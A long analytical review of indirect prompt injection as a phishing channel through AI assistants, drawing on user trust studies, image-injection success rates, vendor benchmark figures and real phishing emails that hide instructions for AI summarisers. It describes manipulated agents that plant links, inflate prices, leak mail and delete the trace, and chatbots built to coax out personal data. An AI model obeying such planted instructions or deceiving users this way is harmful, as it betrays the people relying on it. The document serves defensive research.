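Several features of the study probably made participants more likely to comply. They had no internet access, knew that researchers were observing them and had been told to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice. The laptop was not theirs, so a bad decision had no consequences for them. At home, a user could look the advice up, although O'Shea's search shows that this does not always help. However, the participants had received good advice on only three tasks before the switch, while many people have used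 their assistant for months and may trust it more. The larger user studies in the next section give a better idea of how much that trust matters.

The study had only 15 participants, so its results are also imprecise. Even if they were a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval for the share who followed all the bad advice would be about 27% to 79%. Each row of the trust table covers only five or six people, so one or two different answers could change the order of the topics. Nobody did the tasks without a chatbot, so participants might have come up with some of the weak passwords themselves.

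## Why people trust the answer and whether they notice deception

The Permiso researcher behind the Copilot attack thought his fake alert became more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's own interface. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about assistants in general. They argue that people are suspicious of unsolicited email, so they check it before acting, but when they give an assistant a task, they check only whether it is done and no longer consider whether the result is safe. The assistant's fluent, confident writing also makes its suggestions persuasive, even when an attacker is behind them. A deceptive message should therefore fool more people in an assistant's answer than in an email.

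The conclusion is a comparison:

P(user acts | message in an answer) > P(user acts | same message in an email)

A study in which an assistant easily misleads people is evidence only that the message works when an assistant delivers it. If the same message also works well outside an assistant, an attacker gains little by moving it into one. None of the studies described below used images. They concern what people do after they receive a misleading answer.

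### How carefully people read email

People are not always careful with email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises earlier field experiments. In one, phishing emails had an average click rate of 13.3%, but the rate was 37.3% for an email that threatened the recipient's course registration. In another study, of about 62,000 employees of a British public body, people clicked more often when an email used urgency or authority, and authority had the stronger effect.

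Language models can now tailor such messages to each recipient, which is known as spear phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants who judged AI-written spear-phishing messages chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. These were stated intentions in a survey, where opening a link carries no risk. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that people with a moderate knowledge of phishing felt fairly little suspicion of AI-written emails. They were least suspicious of emails that seemed personal or appeared to come from a credible sender.

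A hijacked assistant can easily have both of these features, because it has access to the user's question and perhaps her mailbox, and its message appears to come from a product she chose to use. A good phishing email also has both, so any advantage the assistant has is over a method that already works.

### Automation bias

The second premise is that people check an assistant's work less. Psychologists call the general tendency automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by opening the link in a fake alert. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a fake login page that an assistant describes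 without a warning.

People check AI answers less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A user who gets a sign-in alert can check it by opening her account settings herself, but clicking the link in the answer is quicker.

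However, people also reject a lot of good advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public as they used an AI decision aid. One sample followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of tumour percentage with AI support. They switched from their own judgement to the AI's in 67 cases. In 38 of these, more than half, they had been right and the AI was wrong, though these 38 were only 7% of all the estimates.

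Most people who see a security alert lack the training to form their own opinion before they read an AI assistant's answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study of clinical decision aids in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong AI advice. The paper also describes false confirmation, in which an AI recommendation matches a trained pathologist's own mistake and reinforces it. False reassurance could similarly reinforce the mistake of a user who already half believes that a fake login page is genuine.

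### Source credibility and fluent writing

Research on persuasion between people has found that a message has more effect if its source is credible, meaning that it seems trustworthy, likeable and expert. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that most work on persuasion by language models has neglected source credibility. When an assistant presents an attacker's alert as its own, users judge the alert by the assistant's credibility because they do not know an attacker is involved.

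*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons why a language model's advice may seem more credible than advice from older automated systems. The advice comes with a fluent explanation, and the model writes in the same voice about every subject. A person who has had good help with spreadsheets cannot tell from the tone that the advice about her firewall is worse.

The AI label itself does not seem to raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a nationally representative US sample, participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average. Reference links and citations made them trust the AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. A planted link could therefore make an answer more believable as well as lead users to the attacker's page.

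### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They rated their confidence, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered those again. To establish a track record, a "helpful" assistant argued for the correct answer in each of the first four conversations, while an "unhelpful" one argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

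The third of four experiments had 420 students. The last question was the one that each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, both assistants argued for the wrong answer, including the one that had been right until then. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

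| Assistant's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the students did not adjust to an assistant's record. The assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had been right persuaded 38%, a difference that is not statistically significant. With feedback, they followed the accurate assistant far more often than the inaccurate one.

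Some people would change their answers without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of this as:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 to 1. The probability of switching by chance falls from one half for someone completely unsure to zero for someone certain. It is about 3% for students as confident as these, so even the unhelpful assistant with no feedback persuaded many times more people than chance would explain.

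The 67% figure comes closest to the case of an injected assistant, which has normally given its user good answers and now gives a bad one. Real users get some feedback on answers, such as whether a formula works or a recipe turns out well, but they get much less on security advice, because the harm from a bad answer may appear only months later.

Unlike the advice in these conversations, a planted link usually comes with only a sentence or two of justification. It is more like the hint, which persuaded 25% of students after a good record with feedback and 19% without feedback. But those students were almost certain of their answers, whereas someone who reads that a new device has signed in to her account usually doesn't know whether that is true. In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the last question, and helpful assistants persuaded them 95% of the time with feedback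 and 90% without.

A follow-up question turns the exchange into a conversation, which helped the assistant in the experiments. But models that had to defend a false answer to someone who disagreed conceded in 11% of conversations, all of them with GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which Jones and colleagues used in the last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations. An injected instruction may influence a model less than the system prompt did in these experiments, so challenging a strange recommendation may still be worthwhile.

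### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everybody received feedback, and the interface called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The gap was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer half the time.

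A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were not experts, however. They had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, often on a subject they knew little about, and their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Of the participants who had an AI adviser, 94% correctly identified it as AI. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of trust in AI from the effect of longer and better-informed arguments. Phishers also face fewer constraints than these human advisers did, because they can take all day to write an email or have a language model write it.

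Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an assistant from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when feedback revealed mistakes. They found no clear sign that people start out wary and come to trust an assistant with experience. An attacker may therefore not need a victim who has used the assistant for months.

People's opinions of an assistant poorly predicted whether they followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability after seeing it fail four times, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on the last question. They also could not tell that it had been instructed to mislead them, and thought an honest mistake was about as likely. A user who gets a bad link from an assistant steered by an image could likewise assume it was an ordinary mistake and keep trusting the rest of the conversation.

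All of this evidence comes from reasoning puzzles. The participants risked no money or accounts, earned nothing for a correct answer, and only had to click an option. Three of the experiments used students at one American university. People may be more careful with a bank password than with a question about how a balloon moves, but these experiments cannot show how much more careful.

### Whether people notice a manipulated agent

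Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab to measure how often people notice that an attacker has manipulated their assistant. They recruited 303 people online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently, and had each of them do three of nine office or everyday tasks with an AI agent. In five of the tasks, an outsider had hidden instructions in a document or web page, so the agent might rank the wrong job applicant first or report too high a score on a depression questionnaire. In the other four, the attacker had tampered with the agent's memory or tools. One agent recommended a malicious software package, and another added ten dollars to the price of a rival taxi service. The attacks worked in 98.9% of test runs with GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, so nearly every participant was exposed to them.

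Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The mildest was a disclaimer shown once at the start, which only 24% of people noticed. The second was a small reminder beside every response. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious and that participants had to acknowledge before continuing. After each task, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

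| Warning | Group size in the text | Group size in the results | Noticed something | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The group sizes in the description of the method do not match those in the results. Li and colleagues give an overall rate of 14.1%, which makes it possible to check which set they used:

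(183 × 8.6% + 60 × 20.0% + 60 × 25.0%) / 303 = 14.1%

(101 × 8.6% + 103 × 20.0% + 99 × 25.0%) / 303 = 17.8%

Only the group sizes in the results fit. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60, so if those sizes are correct, the researchers either used unequal odds or did not assign everyone in the same way. In the second case, the groups could differ in more than the warning they saw, which would make it harder to compare the warnings.

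The percentages also appear to be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. No whole number of people out of the 183 in the disclaimer group gives 8.6%, but 47 of the group's 549 tasks (three per person) does. The same calculation gives 36 of 180 tasks with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. By this count, participants noticed something in 128 of 909 tasks. Another table shows that 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed an attack, which is still low but much higher than the 8.6% in the paper's abstract.

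Li and colleagues also asked participants to describe what was wrong. Their headline figure of 2.7% for correct identification is consistent with the disclaimer group, where it would be 15 of 549 tasks. With the interrupting alert, the rate was 17.2%. To count as correct, a participant had to describe how the attack worked. Users can protect themselves without knowing this, for example by closing the window when a link seems odd.

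### What counts as noticing

HAT-Lab measured noticing by what people reported when asked, which could overstate or understate how many noticed. An answer of "unsure" counted as noticing, and the question may have led people to remember doubts they had not acted on. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something unusual about an honest agent. Other participants may have found a result suspicious but ignored it and seen no reason to mention it.

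Some of the attacks also left little to notice. A participant could spot an odd foreign spelling in a cover letter by reading it, but she would have needed to look up the taxi fare elsewhere to discover that it was inflated. The mail agent sent private details to the attacker, then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. A fake alert or a phishing link is more visible because the user has to see it for the attack to work.

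The warnings helped most when the result was easy to check. Replacing the disclaimer with the interrupting alert raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the taxi task and from 9.3% to 15% for the email task. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people and 40% is eight. The overall improvement over the disclaimer is large, but the difference between the reminder (36 tasks) and the alert (45 tasks) could easily be chance.

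Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks. Some may have dismissed the alert out of habit. Others may have answered that the output was fine because the question was not about the alert. The alert also depends on the software recognising something suspicious, so it could not help with an injection that the software missed.

Participants who missed the attack despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alerts made him feel safer overall. People seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that somebody was looking after their security. A visible warning system could therefore make an unflagged phishing link look safer.

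How cautious users considered themselves did not predict whether they noticed attacks. About three quarters said they often or always double-checked AI output, and they noticed attacks 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those who checked less. Users' confidence in spotting problems also made hardly any difference. People who trusted the agent during a task noticed an attack 7% of the time, compared with 23% for those who did not. This gap may not mean that trust lowers vigilance, because the researchers measured trust after the task, when noticing a strange result could already have reduced it. When Li and colleagues split people into high and low groups by their trust before the experiment, that trust did not predict how often they noticed attacks.

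### Do experts do worse?

IT professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants did, whichever type of warning they saw. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that professionals use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and overlook tampering with the process behind it. One professional said he missed the risk alerts because he was concentrating on solving the problem.

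The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the disclaimer group, professionals noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks and the others in 33 of 342. Li and colleagues report no significance test for this gap. A simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.24, so equally observant groups would often differ this much by chance. The most striking contrast is in the malicious package task, where 8.1% of other participants noticed something and no professionals did. That task probably included about 22 professionals and 37 others, so the 8.1% would be three people.

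The safer conclusion is that technical knowledge did not help. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics or logic also resisted false arguments no better than anyone else, though people who enjoy thinking hard did slightly better. But the finding should not be extended to every kind of knowledge. Participants in the study by Lit and colleagues were quick to distrust advice about screen locks because they understood the danger. An IT professional may know little about how injections work, and someone who does know might behave quite differently.

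### Chatbots that ask for personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how people respond when a chatbot asks them for information. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models with four system prompts. One prompt made an ordinary chatbot, and the other three told the model to collect personal details. The attacker in this study builds the chatbot rather than injecting instructions from outside, but the users faced a similar problem because they could not see the instructions.

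The "direct" chatbots asked openly for personal details. The "user-benefit" chatbots were supposed to help with the user's request first and then ask. The "reciprocal" chatbots also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised not to judge. All three collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary chatbot, mostly details such as age, hobbies and country.

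The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, but people rated them as riskier for their privacy and more often reported giving them false or incomplete answers. One participant said it felt like an interrogation. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of fake data by comparing conversations with the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 involved the direct or user-benefit chatbots, four involved the reciprocal ones and three involved the ordinary one.

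Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones and thought their questions equally relevant. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that in their puzzle conversations, an assistant that opened with flattery was more likely to persuade the participant, though they could not tell whether the flattery was the cause. This suggests that how an injected assistant leads up to a request matters a lot. A sudden demand for contact details during a chat about siblings put off one of Zhan and colleagues' participants.

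Zhan and colleagues also tried collecting the same kind of information with an optional form, offered before the chat in return for a more personal experience. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, while more than 90% did so to the malicious chatbots. Just 6% answered every question on the form, compared with over 80% in the chats. This is direct evidence that people tell an assistant things that they leave out elsewhere. But the methods also differed in how persistently they asked, since people could easily skip the form, while the chatbots kept asking throughout a conversation that participants had agreed to have. The researchers also did not ask for passwords, which people have been told for decades not to share.

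### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to compare how many people click the same lure in an email and in an assistant's answer. The available studies compare assistants with human advisers, one-line hints or forms, and HAT-Lab has no such comparison. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that steering an agent does not by itself show that users act on the result, but its tests used simulated users. The claim that assistants make phishing more effective is therefore an inference from separate findings.

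The rates in these studies cannot fill this gap because they measure different things. Field studies of phishing often count clicks among everyone who was sent an email, including those who never opened it. Jones and colleagues counted changed answers among people who had just spent a minute or more in conversation, and Li and colleagues counted reports of something unusual. Comparing the 13.3% click rate for phishing emails with the 67% of people who abandoned a correct answer would misleadingly make assistants look five times as dangerous.

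Phishing might even work better by email than through an AI assistant. People expect sign-in alerts by email because genuine companies send them that way, whereas an alert at the end of a summary of an unrelated web page is strange. People also seem to open fewer links when an AI has already answered their question. *Straight to the Product* (2026) cites a July 2025 report in which the Pew Research Center found that Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared. That habit would protect them from a planted link, but not from a phone number or bad advice.

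The closest evidence on whether people notice such deception comes from research on shopping. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports that chatbots significantly shifted people's preference between two products without their noticing. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 67% and 88% of participants, depending on the version, noticed products or brands in a chatbot's answers, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Users might likewise see a planted phishing link without suspecting that an attacker put it there. However, they have more reason to be careful about a page that asks for their password than about a recommended product.

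Phishing researchers could also borrow a design from the shopping studies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw sponsored products on an ordinary search page and others saw them in a chat. In one version of the chat, the model described the products neutrally, and in another it had instructions to promote them. The researchers recorded what people chose and asked which products they thought were sponsored.

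A phishing trial could show the same fake alert, word for word, to some people in an email and to others at the end of an assistant's summary, with a link to a harmless page. It would have to count only people who had the message on their screen, so that unopened emails did not distort the result. If 13.3% of the email group clicked, about 480 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% click rate in the assistant group. The two groups together would be roughly twice as many people as Zhan and colleagues recruited. A third group could get the same alert after asking about a screenshot, to test whether people who had chosen and looked at the image themselves were any more suspicious of the answer.

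## What the measured success rates show

A trial like that would count clicks, but most of the studies covered so far measure something that happens earlier, and they use "success" for several different events. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the attacker's web address appeared in the model's answer. Chen and colleagues counted one when the model issued an exact command to a tool or disclosed a private detail. Li and colleagues, who gave people manipulated agents on their HAT-Lab platform, counted how often somebody reported anything unusual. Of these four groups, only Lit and colleagues, whose 15 participants set up a laptop with a chatbot's help, recorded whether people followed the bad advice.

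Any of these events can happen without the others. A model can print the attacker's address while warning the user about it. A user can notice nothing odd about a link and still not open it. Some participants in Lit and colleagues' study also followed advice they distrusted.

Li and colleagues blur the difference between noticing an attack and acting on its result when they discuss their medical task, in which an attacker had tampered with a patient's questionnaire. Participants rated this attack the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that over 92% of the attacks "got through". That figure shows how often participants missed the attack, but not how many would have acted on the report, because nobody had to treat a patient based on it.

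### Each study on the chain

The reader of the share-price chart would give away a password only if the image reached the assistant, the model followed it, and the reader believed the answer and acted on it. The table shows which of these conditions each study measured. "Set up" means the researchers arranged for the condition to hold.

| Study | Image? | Reaches the assistant | Model obeys | User believes | User acts |
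|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Set up | Link in 22% to 31% of answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Set up | Extra line in 0% to 47% of answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Set up | Exact tool call for 47% to 85% of documents on commercial models | Not needed | Not needed |
| Permiso | No | Set up | Shown, but no rate | Not tested | Not tested |
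| Li and colleagues | No | Set up | 98.9% of test runs | Nothing unusual reported in 91.4% of tasks (mildest warning) | Not counted |
| Jones and colleagues | No | Set up | Set up | 67% gave up a correct answer (good record, feedback) | Only clicked a quiz option |
| Lit and colleagues | No | Set up | Set up | Advice trusted in 11 of 28 rated tasks | 12 of 15 people followed at least some |

None of these studies showed people an answer that an image had steered. The image studies measured only the model's output, and the studies with people used misleading answers produced in other ways.

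The first condition has no measurements. Zhang and colleagues' compression tests show that a damaged file can lose its effect, but no study in the table measured how many people who come across a planted picture pass it to an assistant. Researchers have measured the last condition for security settings on a borrowed laptop, but not for opening a link or typing a password.

### A worked calculation

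With so many gaps, it is tempting to combine the numbers that do exist. LLaVA included the attacker's link in 25% of its answers about altered images, and HAT-Lab users with the mildest warning reported nothing unusual in 91.4% of tasks. Multiplying the two gives:

0.25 × 0.914 ≈ 0.23

The 91.4% comes from people using agents built on GPT-4o that had ranked job applicants wrongly or raised the price of a taxi. It doesn't show that an altered image would deceive 23% of the people who ask about it, because these participants had not received a planted link from LLaVA, and a planted link is easier to spot than an inflated fare. They were also not typical users, since about 89% had a degree and 87% used AI every day or frequently.

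The 25% figure has its own limits, because it comes from an open model released in 2023, whose weights the attackers had, and the link was a harmless placeholder. The choice of warning matters less, since using HAT-Lab's figures for the constant reminder or the interrupting alert would lower the product from 23% to 20% or 19%.

Leaving out the other conditions makes a much bigger difference. Suppose 100,000 people see the picture, 1% of them ask an assistant about it, and 10% of those who get the link and notice nothing open it and type a password:

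100,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.914 × 0.10 ≈ 23 people

That is 0.023% of the people who saw the picture, a thousandth of the first result. The 1% and the 10% are invented, and changing either changes the answer in proportion. If 10% of viewers asked an assistant instead of 1%, there would be about 230 victims. Replacing the other invented figure, 10%, with a click rate from a field study of phishing emails would introduce another error. Such rates already account for people who noticed something wrong and didn't click, so the calculation would count those people twice.

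Multiplying averages can also mislead when the conditions depend on each other. Suppose people ask about two altered images equally often. The first causes the assistant to include a phishing link in 45% of answers, and half the users who get the link are suspicious. The second does so in only 5% of answers, and 5% of the users who get the link are suspicious. The average rates are 25% for including a link and 72.5% for the link going unnoticed, which multiply to 18%. The true share of answers with an unnoticed link is 14%. If the two suspicion rates were swapped, the averages would be the same but the true share would be 23%. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers would have to show people the actual answers that an altered image produced.

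### Sampling error

In the study by Lit and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants (80%) followed at least some of the bad advice. Because the sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 96%. The study therefore supports the claim that bad advice from a chatbot can influence many people in this setting, but it can't show whether the share is closer to half or nearly all.

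A result of zero is uncertain too. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives the upper end of the 95% interval:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 3.6%

Many of Chen and colleagues' results are zeros of this kind. Two of the pixel-altering attacks failed on all six models for both goals, so each attack has 12 zeros, each from 100 cases. If all 1,200 trials per attack were independent, the upper limit on each attack's success rate would fall to about 0.3%. But the researchers reused the same 100 documents, so the real limit is probably between 0.3% and 3.6%.

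A rate in that range would be too low for an attacker with a single target but could be enough for a phisher with many. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 trials, yet the same image would plant about 1,000 links if it came up in 100,000 conversations.

Chance also affects the less extreme results. The 47% rate for exact tool calls on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 has an interval of about 37% to 57%. On GPT-5.5, the plain written instruction worked in 9% of cases and the unrefined Repeat-After-Me payload in 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

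Zhang and colleagues had a larger sample, with 60 test questions for each of 15 images, or 900 answers per model. If all 900 were independent, the interval around LLaVA's 25% would be about 22% to 28%. But answers about the same altered image are likely to resemble each other, because some images steer the model better than others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

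effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per image, and ρ measures how alike the answers about one image are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. If ρ were 0.2, the 900 answers would be equivalent to about 70 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 15% to 35%. Testing new images would improve the estimate more than asking more questions about the same 15.

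### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try several times will succeed more often. If each attempt had the same chance p of working and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports benchmark results that can be used to check this formula. The benchmark is by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems with automated attacks.

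| Attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured success rate rises steeply with repeated attempts, but at 100 attempts it is well below the rate extrapolated from a single attempt, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Attackers soon succeed in the easy ones, so most later attempts go into scenarios where nearly every attempt fails. Quoting only the 4.7% would still badly understate the success of a persistent attacker.

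What a percentage means also depends on what the researchers divided by. Anthropic tested the same model as a browser agent against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment, and reported success rates of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. These are shares of all attacks, whereas Gray Swan's 63% is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic made between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each result, so 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successful attacks. These could all have happened in a single environment, or at least one could have happened in every environment, which would be far worse for users.

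Chen and colleagues' paper has a similar problem with its transfer results. They write that 46% of the payloads that worked on Claude also worked on Gemini, which would be about 22 of Claude's 47 successes. But their table gives the transferred payloads a 39% success rate on Gemini. The 46% is that 39% divided by 85%, the success rate for payloads made on Gemini itself.

### Practice and the unknown question

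A phisher who posts a chart on a forum may reach many readers but usually gets only one attempt at each, because a reader who gets a normal answer has no reason to upload the chart again. But the phisher can test payloads on his own account first and post only the one that worked best. The success rate that matters to him is therefore how often a tested payload works on the first attempt, with a question he hasn't seen.

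Chen and colleagues' success rate for getting the exact tool call from GPT-5.5 ranged from 6% without refinement to 47% with up to 1,600 queries on the user's own question. For a phisher who knows which model his victims use, the most relevant rate is the 30% for payloads moved to another document with a different question. If he doesn't know the model, the 20% for payloads made on Claude is closer to his situation, although those payloads still benefited from a known question.

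The 30% success rate on new documents also indicates that many of the payloads behind the 47% were fairly reliable. The search stops at the first successful response, and a model can respond differently to the same input. Over 1,600 queries, even a payload with a 1% chance of working would almost certainly succeed at least once, then usually fail in a real attack. If most of the successes had been lucky in this way, the payloads would rarely have worked on new documents, but they kept about two thirds of their success rate on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

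An attacker who controls the whole image can also choose where the text goes. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues moved the text from the most effective position to less effective ones. In the least effective position, the success rate fell from 47% to 1% on Claude, from 47% to zero on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 36% on Gemini. The headline rates are therefore for well-placed text. An attacker who can add text to only one part of an image, such as a comment that appears in other people's screenshots, may succeed much less often.

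Attackers can adapt to a defence as well as to a model. A test that replays old payloads shows how the model handles those payloads, but a determined attacker would look for new ones. Low success rates in such a test are most reassuring about attackers who reuse published payloads.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives the company's own test results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from competitions earlier in the year. The attacks tried to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

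The attacks date from the first months of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the attackers could not have practised on it. Attackers who did might succeed more often. OpenAI also tested indirect injection with its own automated attacker, and reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. A failure rate of 0.21% per query would mean a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 queries if the queries were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, as the Opus 4.5 results show.

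Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection before releasing it in July 2026. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. These results look better than OpenAI's 8.5%, but the comparison is rough because the companies may have selected different attacks and used different safeguards.

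When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent with an extra protection called Auto Mode, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The success rate was above zero without that protection. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate with Auto Mode could still be as high as 2.8%.

None of these rates is for images alone. The tests of GPT-6 Astra combine coding, tool use and computer use, and the average could hide a weakness in any one of them. The card's section on image inputs reports how safely the model responds when a user combines text and pictures to ask for something forbidden, which is closer to jailbreaking than to injection.

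The nearest figures to a rate for images come from an older model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in two settings:

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

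An agent that operates a graphical interface usually works from screenshots, so at least some of the attacker's instructions probably reached the model as pixels. Liu and colleagues found that models obey commands in images less often than typed ones, which may seem to conflict with the contrast between this setting and the coding environment. One possible explanation is that their models only had to answer questions about a page and could treat everything on it as content. An agent that clicks through menus and dialog boxes has to act on words it sees on the screen, which may make a planted instruction harder to ignore. The two settings also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

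Safeguards helped on the graphical interface, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded about 79% of the time. Eight attempts would have been enough to reach about 79% if each had an independent 17.8% chance, which again suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard.

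Success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark have fallen quickly, from 33.6% after ten attempts on Opus 4.5 to 2.0% after 15 attempts on Opus 5, although the selection of attacks may have changed between the two tests. After these tests, Anthropic published a card for Mythos 5.1 in September, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra may therefore be out of date for people who use the newest models.

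Even a current rate for harmful actions would not show how often an assistant passes on a phishing link. A model that almost never makes an unauthorised payment could still include a planted link more often, since links are a normal part of an answer. It could also ignore both equally well, if it recognises the instruction as an attack. The tests above do not distinguish between these possibilities.

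### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to use indirect prompt injection, but three campaigns that security companies described in 2026 all hid their instructions in text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on emails that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each email contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised it.

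The sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge the sender's reputation. It included a password-protected attachment, which email scanners have trouble inspecting, and gave the recipient the password. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or credential theft. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make her assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

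This false reassurance supports an ordinary phishing email. Barracuda also described an invoice email with an instruction to add to the summary a fake priority action that tells an employee to change a supplier's payment details. Permiso had produced a similar false notice in its tests of Copilot a few months earlier.

Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding the instructions, none of which uses an image: comments in the email's code, text made invisible by formatting, encoded data and zero-width characters. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no confirmed victims. Somebody clearly sent such emails, but it is unclear whether an assistant repeated the false message to anyone or whether anyone acted on it.

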